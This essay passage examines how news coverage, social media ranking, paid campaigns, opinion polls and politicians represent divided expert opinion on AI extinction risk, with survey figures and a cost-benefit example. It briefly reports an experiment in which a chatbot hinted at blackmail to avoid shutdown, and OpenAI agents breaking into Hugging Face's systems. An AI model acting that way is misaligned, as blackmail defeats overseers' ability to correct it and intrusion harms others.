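Inviting one worried expert and one sceptic for balance can also misstate the distribution of expert opinion. On the general question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance below 5%, and 10% gave it a chance of 25% or more. A debate with one guest from each group gives them equal time, though the first group is about four times as large, and leaves out the 48% whose answers fall in between.

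A producer who chose two of the respondents at random would have about an 8% chance (2 × 0.42 × 0.10) of getting one from each of those groups, the pairing that makes the liveliest television. The most common pair from different groups would be someone below 5% and someone between 10% and 25%, and they might agree for much of the programme.

Which side a debate makes look larger than it is depends on the question. A debate about whether extinction is likely exaggerates the number of very worried experts, while one about whether AI safety research deserves more priority exaggerates the number of opponents, since 70% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted it to have more. Debates are still useful for hearing the arguments, and a presenter could correct the impression of an even split by telling the audience how many experts hold each view.

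### Who gets quoted, and about what

Some people believe that extinction dominates news about AI. Studies of coverage up to late 2024 don't support this.

The largest study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers collected 42,853 articles that mentioned AI and used a language model, GPT-4o, to find and classify the harms in them. They identified negative impacts in 16,312 of them.

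| Kind of risk | Share of articles that reported a negative impact |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7.2% is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the whole collection. When the researchers checked 1,060 of the model's classifications by hand, they judged about 15% to be plainly wrong. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so the sample may lack some of the most influential newspapers. But these problems would have to be enormous for extinction to have actually dominated press coverage. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more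 often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). A later version of the study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compares six countries and again finds differences in emphasis.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal and found the elite American press cautious. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned mass job losses. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT, so the study is a useful baseline but can't describe coverage in 2026.

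Its findings about sources are probably less dated. Articles mainly stressed benefits 71% of the time when everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and 12% of the time when nobody quoted did. Among articles that cited former company employees, 56% mainly stressed costs, though there were only 32 such articles. The choice of sources may not set the tone, since journalists who write critical stories may seek out critical sources. Either way, the balance of experts in an article reflects the kind of story it is, so readers can't infer the balance of opinion in the field from it.

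Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to call company staff "experts", and in one case it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The analysis covers only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat doesn't state how many articles it includes. It also doesn't show whether relying on companies makes coverage more alarming or more reassuring, since commercial technology employs both Hubinger and executives who think he is wrong.

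All these studies count articles, not readers. Even if only one article in 40 is about extinction, that could still be what people remember, especially after a week like the one in September 2026, which none of the studies covers.

### What a feed selects

Social media platforms often rank posts by how likely each user is to click, reply or share. This ranking shows more people the posts that provoke many reactions, and the opinions in those posts may come from a small part of the field.

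In Zeteo's article, Hubinger's post, which gave a figure above 10%, had 40.2 million views. Wolfe's, which began by saying that he didn't know his probability, had 506,000, about one-eightieth as many. Hubinger was more senior and posted three hours earlier, which may explain some of the difference. But someone following the story on X was far more likely to see an expert give a probability than say he didn't know it.

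Experiments show that ranking can change what people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter (now X) chose for its users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The ranked posts were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts selected by the ranking. The effect on opinions is less clear. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes.

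Neither experiment involved AI risk, so they can't show how much ranking contributed to Coxon's 150 million views. Ranking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because X also ranked posts when Leike and Sharma resigned. Lichtenberg points to a change in the audience. By September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and many were already angry with AI companies when the warning appeared.

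Creators adapt to what gets a response. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the new title made it more prominent than the researchers had.

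### Paid messages

Some messages about AI risk reach people because an organisation has paid for them. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. All the videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

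The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

A viewer who sees the same warning on several unrelated channels may think many people reached the same conclusion independently, when one funder may have paid all of those channels. A paid message can still be true, and the creators don't all follow a script. Hank Green, the host whose channel ran the SciShow episode, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

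Companies and investors who oppose strict regulation also pay for messages. The Inquirer reports that super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have called AI safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. The label makes concern about AI look like the view of a single camp, but in surveys the people concerned range from those who put the risk at 1% and want more safety research to those who put it at 90%.

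Companies can also appear on both sides. OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and its chief scientist warned in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

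It is hard to judge which side's paid messages reach more people, because the Inquirer gives audience figures and a monthly budget for the safety groups but not for the super PACs.

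## What the public and researchers take experts to believe

People who follow news about AI form some idea of what experts think. Writers on public opinion often confuse whether that idea is accurate with whether the people who hold it are worried about AI themselves.

### Three things to measure

Suppose the median expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. A newspaper reader puts it at 2%, but after a month of alarming headlines she believes the typical expert says 30%. She is less worried than the experts but greatly overestimates how worried they are. She heard an exaggerated version of their warnings and didn't believe it, but a pollster who asks only for her own estimate and compares it with the experts' 5% may conclude that the warnings never reached her.

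Expert surveys and opinion polls ask respondents for their own beliefs. To find out what people think experts believe, a pollster has to ask them to guess, for example, how many AI researchers out of 100 see at least a 10% chance of extinction. Climate researchers have asked questions like this for years. There are few, if any, such studies on AI risk, and none has become well known.

One question in a September 2026 poll comes fairly close to asking what the public thinks experts believe. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These answers concern the sincerity of a few prominent people, and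 someone could think Anthropic's chief executive is sincere while believing that hardly any researchers agree with him.

There is also some evidence about what specialists think the public believes. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the research team and a group of forecasters predicted how Americans would answer a survey. They underestimated how much people cared about the treatment of sentient AI, but not how threatened people felt by AI.

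### Researchers guess at their colleagues' views

The best evidence on how well AI researchers know one another's opinions comes from natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from May and June 2022 in which researchers agreed or disagreed with 32 statements. Respondents also guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each, choosing a band such as 20–40%. The averages below treat each guess as the midpoint of its band.

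| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
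| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

Respondents were most wrong about scaling. They thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in it, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what most of the field thought. Researchers who believed in scaling may have been more vocal.

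Researchers' average guess of how many of their colleagues worry about catastrophe was almost exactly right. That counts against the idea that researchers must be badly mistaken about this, although an average can be right even when most individual guesses are wrong.

Individual guesses were much less accurate than the averages for the catastrophe question suggest. In a longer version of the paper from 2022, Michael and colleagues report the average error across all the statements. It was smallest, at 18.5 percentage points, among people who were only slightly confident in their guesses, and largest, at 20.9 points, among those who were completely confident. Some error was unavoidable, because a respondent who chose the right band could still be up to 10 points away from the true figure.

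The table may also overstate the misjudgements. People who don't know the answer tend to guess near the middle, which makes any very popular or very unpopular view look misjudged. Respondents were also guessing about all 6,323 active authors in the field, while the "actual" figures come from the 327 who took part, most of whom were academics and most of whom used Twitter. If enthusiasts for scaling worked at companies and ignored the survey, the guess of 47% may have been less wrong than it seems. The shortage of industry respondents can't explain the result on other disciplines, though, because 68% of those who did respond agreed with that statement, still well above the average guess of 53%.

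All of this was before ChatGPT, and opinion about scaling has surely changed since. Nobody has asked a comparable group of AI researchers to guess how their colleagues' estimates of extinction risk are distributed. That would be harder than guessing what share of them hold a particular view.

### How the 36% was reported

The statement about catastrophe began "It is plausible that", and the 36% includes people who agreed only weakly. Michael and colleagues had told respondents to choose "weakly agree" even for a slight preference. Some respondents who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war, so the 36% probably understates how many were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and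 members of under-represented minorities (53%).

Most respondents who thought such a catastrophe plausible also expected the field's future effect on the world to be good. This group made up 23% of all respondents. Michael and colleagues infer that these respondents didn't necessarily take "plausible" to mean "likely", or that they thought the benefits might outweigh the risk.

Most newspapers found the result in Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, an annual report that included it among many other findings. In the Fortune article *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, Bove (2023) attributes the view to "a third of researchers" and later refers to "the Stanford researchers surveyed". But the survey's organisers worked at other universities, and their respondents came from the whole field. Bove also writes that 36% did not regard AI's importance "as a positive", but most of them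 did.

The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from the organisers' short label for the statement, a label respondents never saw. It misled some readers. The Jerusalem Post, for example, asked how AI could lead to "a nuclear catastrophe" and said the survey hadn't quite explained this. The survey had no reason to explain it, because the statement used nuclear war only to indicate how bad the outcome would be.

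News reports changed the survey's verb more than its number. Fox News correctly named the language-processing community as the group surveyed and wrote that 36% said AI decisions "could" cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. Improve the News' *Survey* said that 36% "fear" one, then offered two opposite interpretations, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other for carrying on. IT-Online, relying on the company Atlas VPN, reported that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI *will* cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. A respondent who thought the chance was 2% could have agreed with the survey's original statement, but not with the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

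Other writers left out the minority's size or emphasized it. A forum post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, has "major catastrophe plausible" in its title, as if this were the field's view, although 64% of those who took a side rejected it. With the heading "Only a third of researchers think AI could cause catastrophe. Only?", IEEE Spectrum openly acknowledged that the same figure can sound small or large.

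### Experts and the public on the same questions

Pew Research Center published the best-known comparison of experts and the public in April 2025. In the second half of 2024, it surveyed American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Most experts (76%) also expected AI to benefit them personally, while 24% of the public expected to benefit and 43% expected to be harmed. In a Pew survey published in September 2025, 53% of Americans said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively.

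These figures are good evidence that experts are more hopeful about AI in general, but weak evidence about how likely they think extinction is, because many of the machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected good outcomes and still gave the worst one at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues also note that Pew's experts, despite their optimism, wanted more regulation, as did the public.

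O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with members of the British public who had answered similar questions in 2023. Here too the gap was widest on benefits. 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. But when both groups chose possible harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from around the world and answered a year later, so small differences between the groups mean little, but the gap of 35 percentage points on benefits is large.

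*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found a gap on risks as well. 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments. The average risk rating was 34.7% among the public and 19.3% among the experts. These figures are points on a rating scale, not probabilities, and the public's average benefit rating was −5.2%. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that the public was deeply concerned about a total loss of human control, while the experts thought it highly unlikely.

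Experts sometimes expect more harm from AI than the public does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The study of 71 developments may help explain the difference, since its experts thought the developments more likely to happen than the public did. Someone who expects AI to spread quickly into power grids and banks has more reason to expect an expensive accident, even if they dismiss the idea of a robot uprising. People may also answer differently when asked for a probability than when asked how risky something feels.

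Experts' feelings about AI are also more mixed than a contrast between hopeful experts and a fearful public suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists, and members of the public, by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that 21% of the public shared. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive.

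### Polls before and after September 2026

Politico's poll was one of several that appeared in the weeks after the warnings from AI company staff. In it, 17% of Americans said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". The Express Tribune puts the total at about two-thirds, though these figures add up to 63%.

Landymore (2026) reported the result as fear in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The pollsters had asked how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk "moderate" without being terrified of it. There is a majority only if the "moderate" answers are counted. The answer options also have no fixed probabilities, so it is unclear whether a "significant" risk means 2% or 40%, or whether the people who chose it disagree with the median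 expert.

There is little evidence for the change in opinion that "now" in the headline suggests. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It also reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the university's March poll, but fear of extinction could have risen without affecting that answer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had reported the previous November that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that the figure was holding steady. The polls show that a majority was concerned well before Coxon's post, but because their countries and wordings differ, they can't show whether concern grew by a few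 points in September.

The answers on policy varied with the options offered. Politico's pollsters contrasted pausing development with continuing it, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some who chose Politico's pause would presumably have preferred a slowdown. In October, the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view and 27% thought the pace was about right.

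Many respondents may have formed their view of AI without considering what researchers think, for example because they expect to lose their jobs, so these polls don't necessarily show that the public has accepted the experts' warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who gave some of those warnings. Respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

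### Headlines and messages about agreement

Experiments are better than polls at showing whether coverage changes minds, because participants are randomly assigned what to read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with about 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more.

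This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from current problems. The experiments measured people's own concerns right after they read the headlines, so the results can't show how long the effect lasts or whether the headlines changed how much people think experts agree.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages, with 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, and jobs and children had the most. The researchers include campaigners looking for effective messages, so they tested whether people would act. A message can change beliefs without getting anyone to join a campaign. They argue that people tend to turn away from reminders of death. The 150 million views of Coxon's post are some evidence against that argument, though viewing a post takes much less commitment than writing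 to a legislator.

None of this involved telling people how many experts agree. Most research on that subject concerns climate change. The gateway belief model predicts that people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree will raise their estimate of the agreement. This should make them more convinced that climate change is real and worrying, and therefore more willing to support action. The effect can also work in reverse. *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, which in turn tended to lower their belief in human-caused climate change and their support for action.

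*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), the largest international test of its kind, found that telling people about the consensus mainly changes their estimates of how many experts agree. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. These participants' estimates of the agreement became clearly more accurate. Their belief in climate change and their worry about it rose only slightly, and the message did not directly increase their support for public action.

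Similar messages can affect opinions about AI, at least when they concern its benefits. In the two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, messages about scientific agreement made people perceive more agreement among scientists. This made them more favourable and hopeful, and so more supportive of AI research. People therefore seem to use what they think scientists believe when they form a view of AI.

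There is good reason to doubt that the climate result carries over to AI risk. Campaigners can truthfully tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree on the cause of warming, but no comparable figure exists for extinction from AI. To be truthful about that risk, they would have to say that some researchers put the chance at zero and others above 50%. Telling people that experts agree would be false, even though it might well persuade them.

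The direction of the effect is also unclear. People often underestimate agreement among climate scientists, so learning the correct figure moves most of them in the same direction. With AI, an accurate summary would reassure someone who thinks the typical expert puts the risk at 30%, but alarm someone who thinks experts dismiss it. If the two groups were the same size, average concern might not change even though everyone had learned something.

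People may also give less weight to what AI researchers say. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports on surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. That distrust could make them discount reassurance from AI researchers, and might make them take a warning more seriously because it would confirm what they already suspected, though nobody seems to have tested either effect.

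### Is the public mistaken?

When experts and the public disagree, people often assume the public is wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares views on existential risk from AI among the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, surveyed before and after the event, with those of the machine-learning authors AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Because the audience chose to attend a talk on the subject, it can't represent the public.

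Even if people in a proper national sample gave far higher estimates than the experts, this wouldn't show that they misunderstand the experts, because they might know that most researchers give lower figures. It also wouldn't show that they are wrong about the danger, unless the experts' median is a good forecast, which nobody has established. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers have commonly blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed.

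The evidence supports the claim that people in Britain and the United States expect less good from AI than researchers do. Whether they are also more worried about disasters depends on the disaster and on how the pollster asks. The public may overestimate how much experts agree, or how frightened they are, but no poll described here tested this. A pollster could do so with one extra question, asking people to guess how many machine-learning researchers out of 100 see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts' 2023 survey would provide a rough figure for comparison, since 38% to 51% of its respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10%.

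## Using divided expert opinion in policy

Politicians have presented the same expert statement both as a united warning and as one side of an argument. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament as a warning from leading AI developers, academics and experts. The following month Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same sentence in a speech but added that "some experts think it will never happen at all". He argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing despite the disagreement.

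Officials who give a number can be just as hard to interpret. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is three times the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. People would have guessed a much lower number from her description of her views, and might have taken her for a pessimist if they had heard only the 15%.

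### Washington in September 2026

On 8 September, the researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger posted warnings about extinction that spread widely. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

Some members of Congress claimed more agreement than anyone had measured. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. Like Coxon's phrase, this could mean a few employees or nearly all of them. Representative Greg Landsman also claimed agreement on policy when he told Axios that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". At the time, campaign groups backed by Meta and OpenAI were attacking advocates of AI safety rules.

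News coverage varied in the same way. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) summarised the week as "experts fear technology could lead to human extinction". *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, attributed the warnings to "two Anthropic researchers", which told readers how many people had made them. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) described a "long-running debate", so readers at least knew there was another side.

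People who dismissed the warnings mostly talked about fear and motives. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". The phrase makes a worry that surveys have long recorded sound like one person's. Michael didn't deny that AI could do harm, and said the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce it. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its staff's warnings.

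President Trump's language hardened over five days. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that he first said his priority was to stay ahead of China. By 13 September he was saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). A day later he called the concerns part of a "sick conspiracy", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026), and then a "hoax", according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

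The surveys from 2022 and 2023 are evidence against a hoax because they show that researchers were already concerned before September 2026. The researchers may still be wrong about the risk.

A senior House Democrat told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A lawmaker who dismisses predictions on that basis will ignore the experts with the highest risk estimates, however many there are. The same Democrat wanted a select committee on AI, partly so that its members could learn about the subject on everyone else's behalf.

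### Influence or timing?

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, something a decade of hearings had failed to do. But its subheading says the resignation "reignited" a bipartisan push, which means the push already existed. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) names two senators who were pressing for a vote on their bill, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. They had announced a joint framework for AI legislation in September 2023, so they were working together well before Coxon's post, though the post may explain why they pressed for a vote that week.

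Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were about to introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Solender lists the bill among the proposals that followed the warnings, but Common Dreams reports that the two had announced it the week before, so Sanders used the warnings to support a position he already held. The day after Coxon's post, Axios reported that Sanders would brief senators from both parties on AI's "extraordinary dangers". He could have arranged the briefing in a day or been planning it for weeks.

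Lawmakers had other reasons to act. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another developer, Hugging Face, weeks earlier. Voters had wanted rules before any of this. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 78% favored mandatory safety standards over no regulation, while 8% favored no regulation. The institute is a think tank that supports regulation, but question wording alone can't explain a 70-point gap.

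The warnings affected what politicians talked about. Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI the day after Coxon's post, and Michael and Trump were both responding to it. There is much less evidence that the warnings affected legislation. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four working days left before the election, and its leaders planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. To show that the warnings influenced a law, a historian would need evidence such as a lawmaker's account of changing sides because of them.

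### A decision at 5% and at 16%

William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, called for a pause without relying on how many experts agree. He said that "even a 5% chance" of a disaster, such as a bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy, was too great. He may be right, but the conclusion also depends on the downsides of a pause and how much of the risk it would remove.

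Suppose a measure costs 1% of everything at stake and removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the measure lowers it by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.5% of what is at stake, less than the measure costs. The measure breaks even at a risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. In general, the break-even risk is the measure's cost divided by the share of the risk it removes.

| Figure used for the risk | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
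|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median, 2022) | 0.04% | −0.96% |
| 5% (machine-learning authors' median, 2023) | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| 9% (their mean on the general question) | 0.9% | −0.1% |
| 16.2% (their mean on the direct question) | 1.62% | +0.62% |
| 34% (safety leaders' mean, 2026) | 3.4% | +2.4% |

For a government that trusts every respondent equally, the mean is a better guide here than the median, because the benefit rises in proportion to the risk. But the same people's mean was 9% on one question and 16.2% on another, and the measure fails at the first figure and passes at the second. Trusting everyone equally and leaving out the people who didn't reply are also choices. The survey also had no question about what safeguards respondents assumed, so a researcher who says 5% may already be counting on the measure under discussion. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses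 an asteroid to explain the problem. If everyone is sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction is close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it.

The measure's cost and effect are also uncertain, and experts' views of them may be correlated with their views of the risk. Suppose half of the experts put the risk at 2% and think the measure would remove a fifth of it. The other half put the risk at 30% but think the measure would remove only a fiftieth, because any system dangerous enough to worry them would evade it. Multiplying the average risk of 16% by the average reduction of 11% gives a benefit of nearly 1.8%. But the first half expects a benefit of 0.4% and the second half 0.6%, so no expert thinks the measure is worth its cost.

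An analyst who keeps the whole distribution can catch this kind of mistake by working out the answer for each expert before averaging. The distribution also shows how many experts would object. On the direct question, 47% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, so about half of respondents would think this measure at least broke even, if they accepted its assumed cost and effect. The distribution also shows how much could be lost by adopting or rejecting the measure. If the risk is zero, adopting it wastes 1% of the stakes, but if the risk is 50%, rejecting it forgoes a net gain of 4%.

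The choice of risk estimate matters less for measures that have other benefits. If better computer security at AI companies also prevented ordinary crime, and that benefit was worth 0.8% of the stakes, the remaining cost would be 0.2% and the break-even risk would drop from 10% to 2%. Researchers who put the risk at 3% and at 30% could then both support the measure, for different reasons. Such measures can also be popular. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans supported cybersecurity requirements for AI developers. But a measure mild enough to suit people who see almost no risk may do too little if the risk is high.

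A government could also pay for more information before deciding. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. A government that agreed with him might still want more information to rule out the less likely possibility that the risk is higher.

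The example shows how much it could be worth to learn the true risk before acting. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, for an average of 16%. Adopting the measure at once gains 0.6% of the stakes on average. Finding out first, and adopting the measure only if the risk is 30%, gains 2% half of the time, or 1% on average. The information is therefore worth up to 0.4% of the stakes, which could justify a great deal of testing. But if waiting would lose more than about a quarter of the measure's benefit, it is better to act at once.

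No single study is likely to settle how large the risk is. In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers expected that answering even one of the best questions would bring the two camps only slightly closer. Information like that is worth gathering if it is easy to get, but it is a poor reason to delay a decision.

### The comparison with dams and reactors

Some experts compare AI's risks with the limits engineers set on dangerous structures, without weighing costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study that produced the 21.5% figure, argues that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the MIT Sloan press release.

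The experts' estimate of a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. Under the US Bureau of Reclamation's dam-safety guidelines, which the paper cites, the case for repairs grows once a dam's estimated chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. The experts' figure is about 200 times that, so it would exceed the threshold even if they had overstated the risk a hundredfold.

The comparison depends on the two numbers being the same kind of thing. The paper warns in a footnote that the means are not "calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches what later happens, and nobody can check it for a catastrophe that has never occurred. Dam engineers also use judgement, but they have long records on concrete, floods and earthquakes to inform it. In its conclusion, the paper omits the footnote's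 caution and calls the level unacceptable "under most risk-governance frameworks".

Dam safety limits are mainly about deaths, while the Delphi study counts a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. A regulator can also order a dam's owner to repair it or drain the reservoir, but "competitive dynamics", one of the risks on the study's list, has no owner whom a regulator could order to act.

The researchers also write that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference. Even a tenth of 10% is about 20 times the dam guideline. The comparison is therefore a fair reason to ask why AI has no similar safety regime, but it can't show that AI has exceeded a limit, because no agency has set one for estimates like these.

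### Are the probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep such estimates out of policy altogether. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Insurers use past cases, but no past case resembles human extinction by AI. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

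A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the other to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Superforecasters could therefore have excellent records even if they greatly exaggerate tiny risks.

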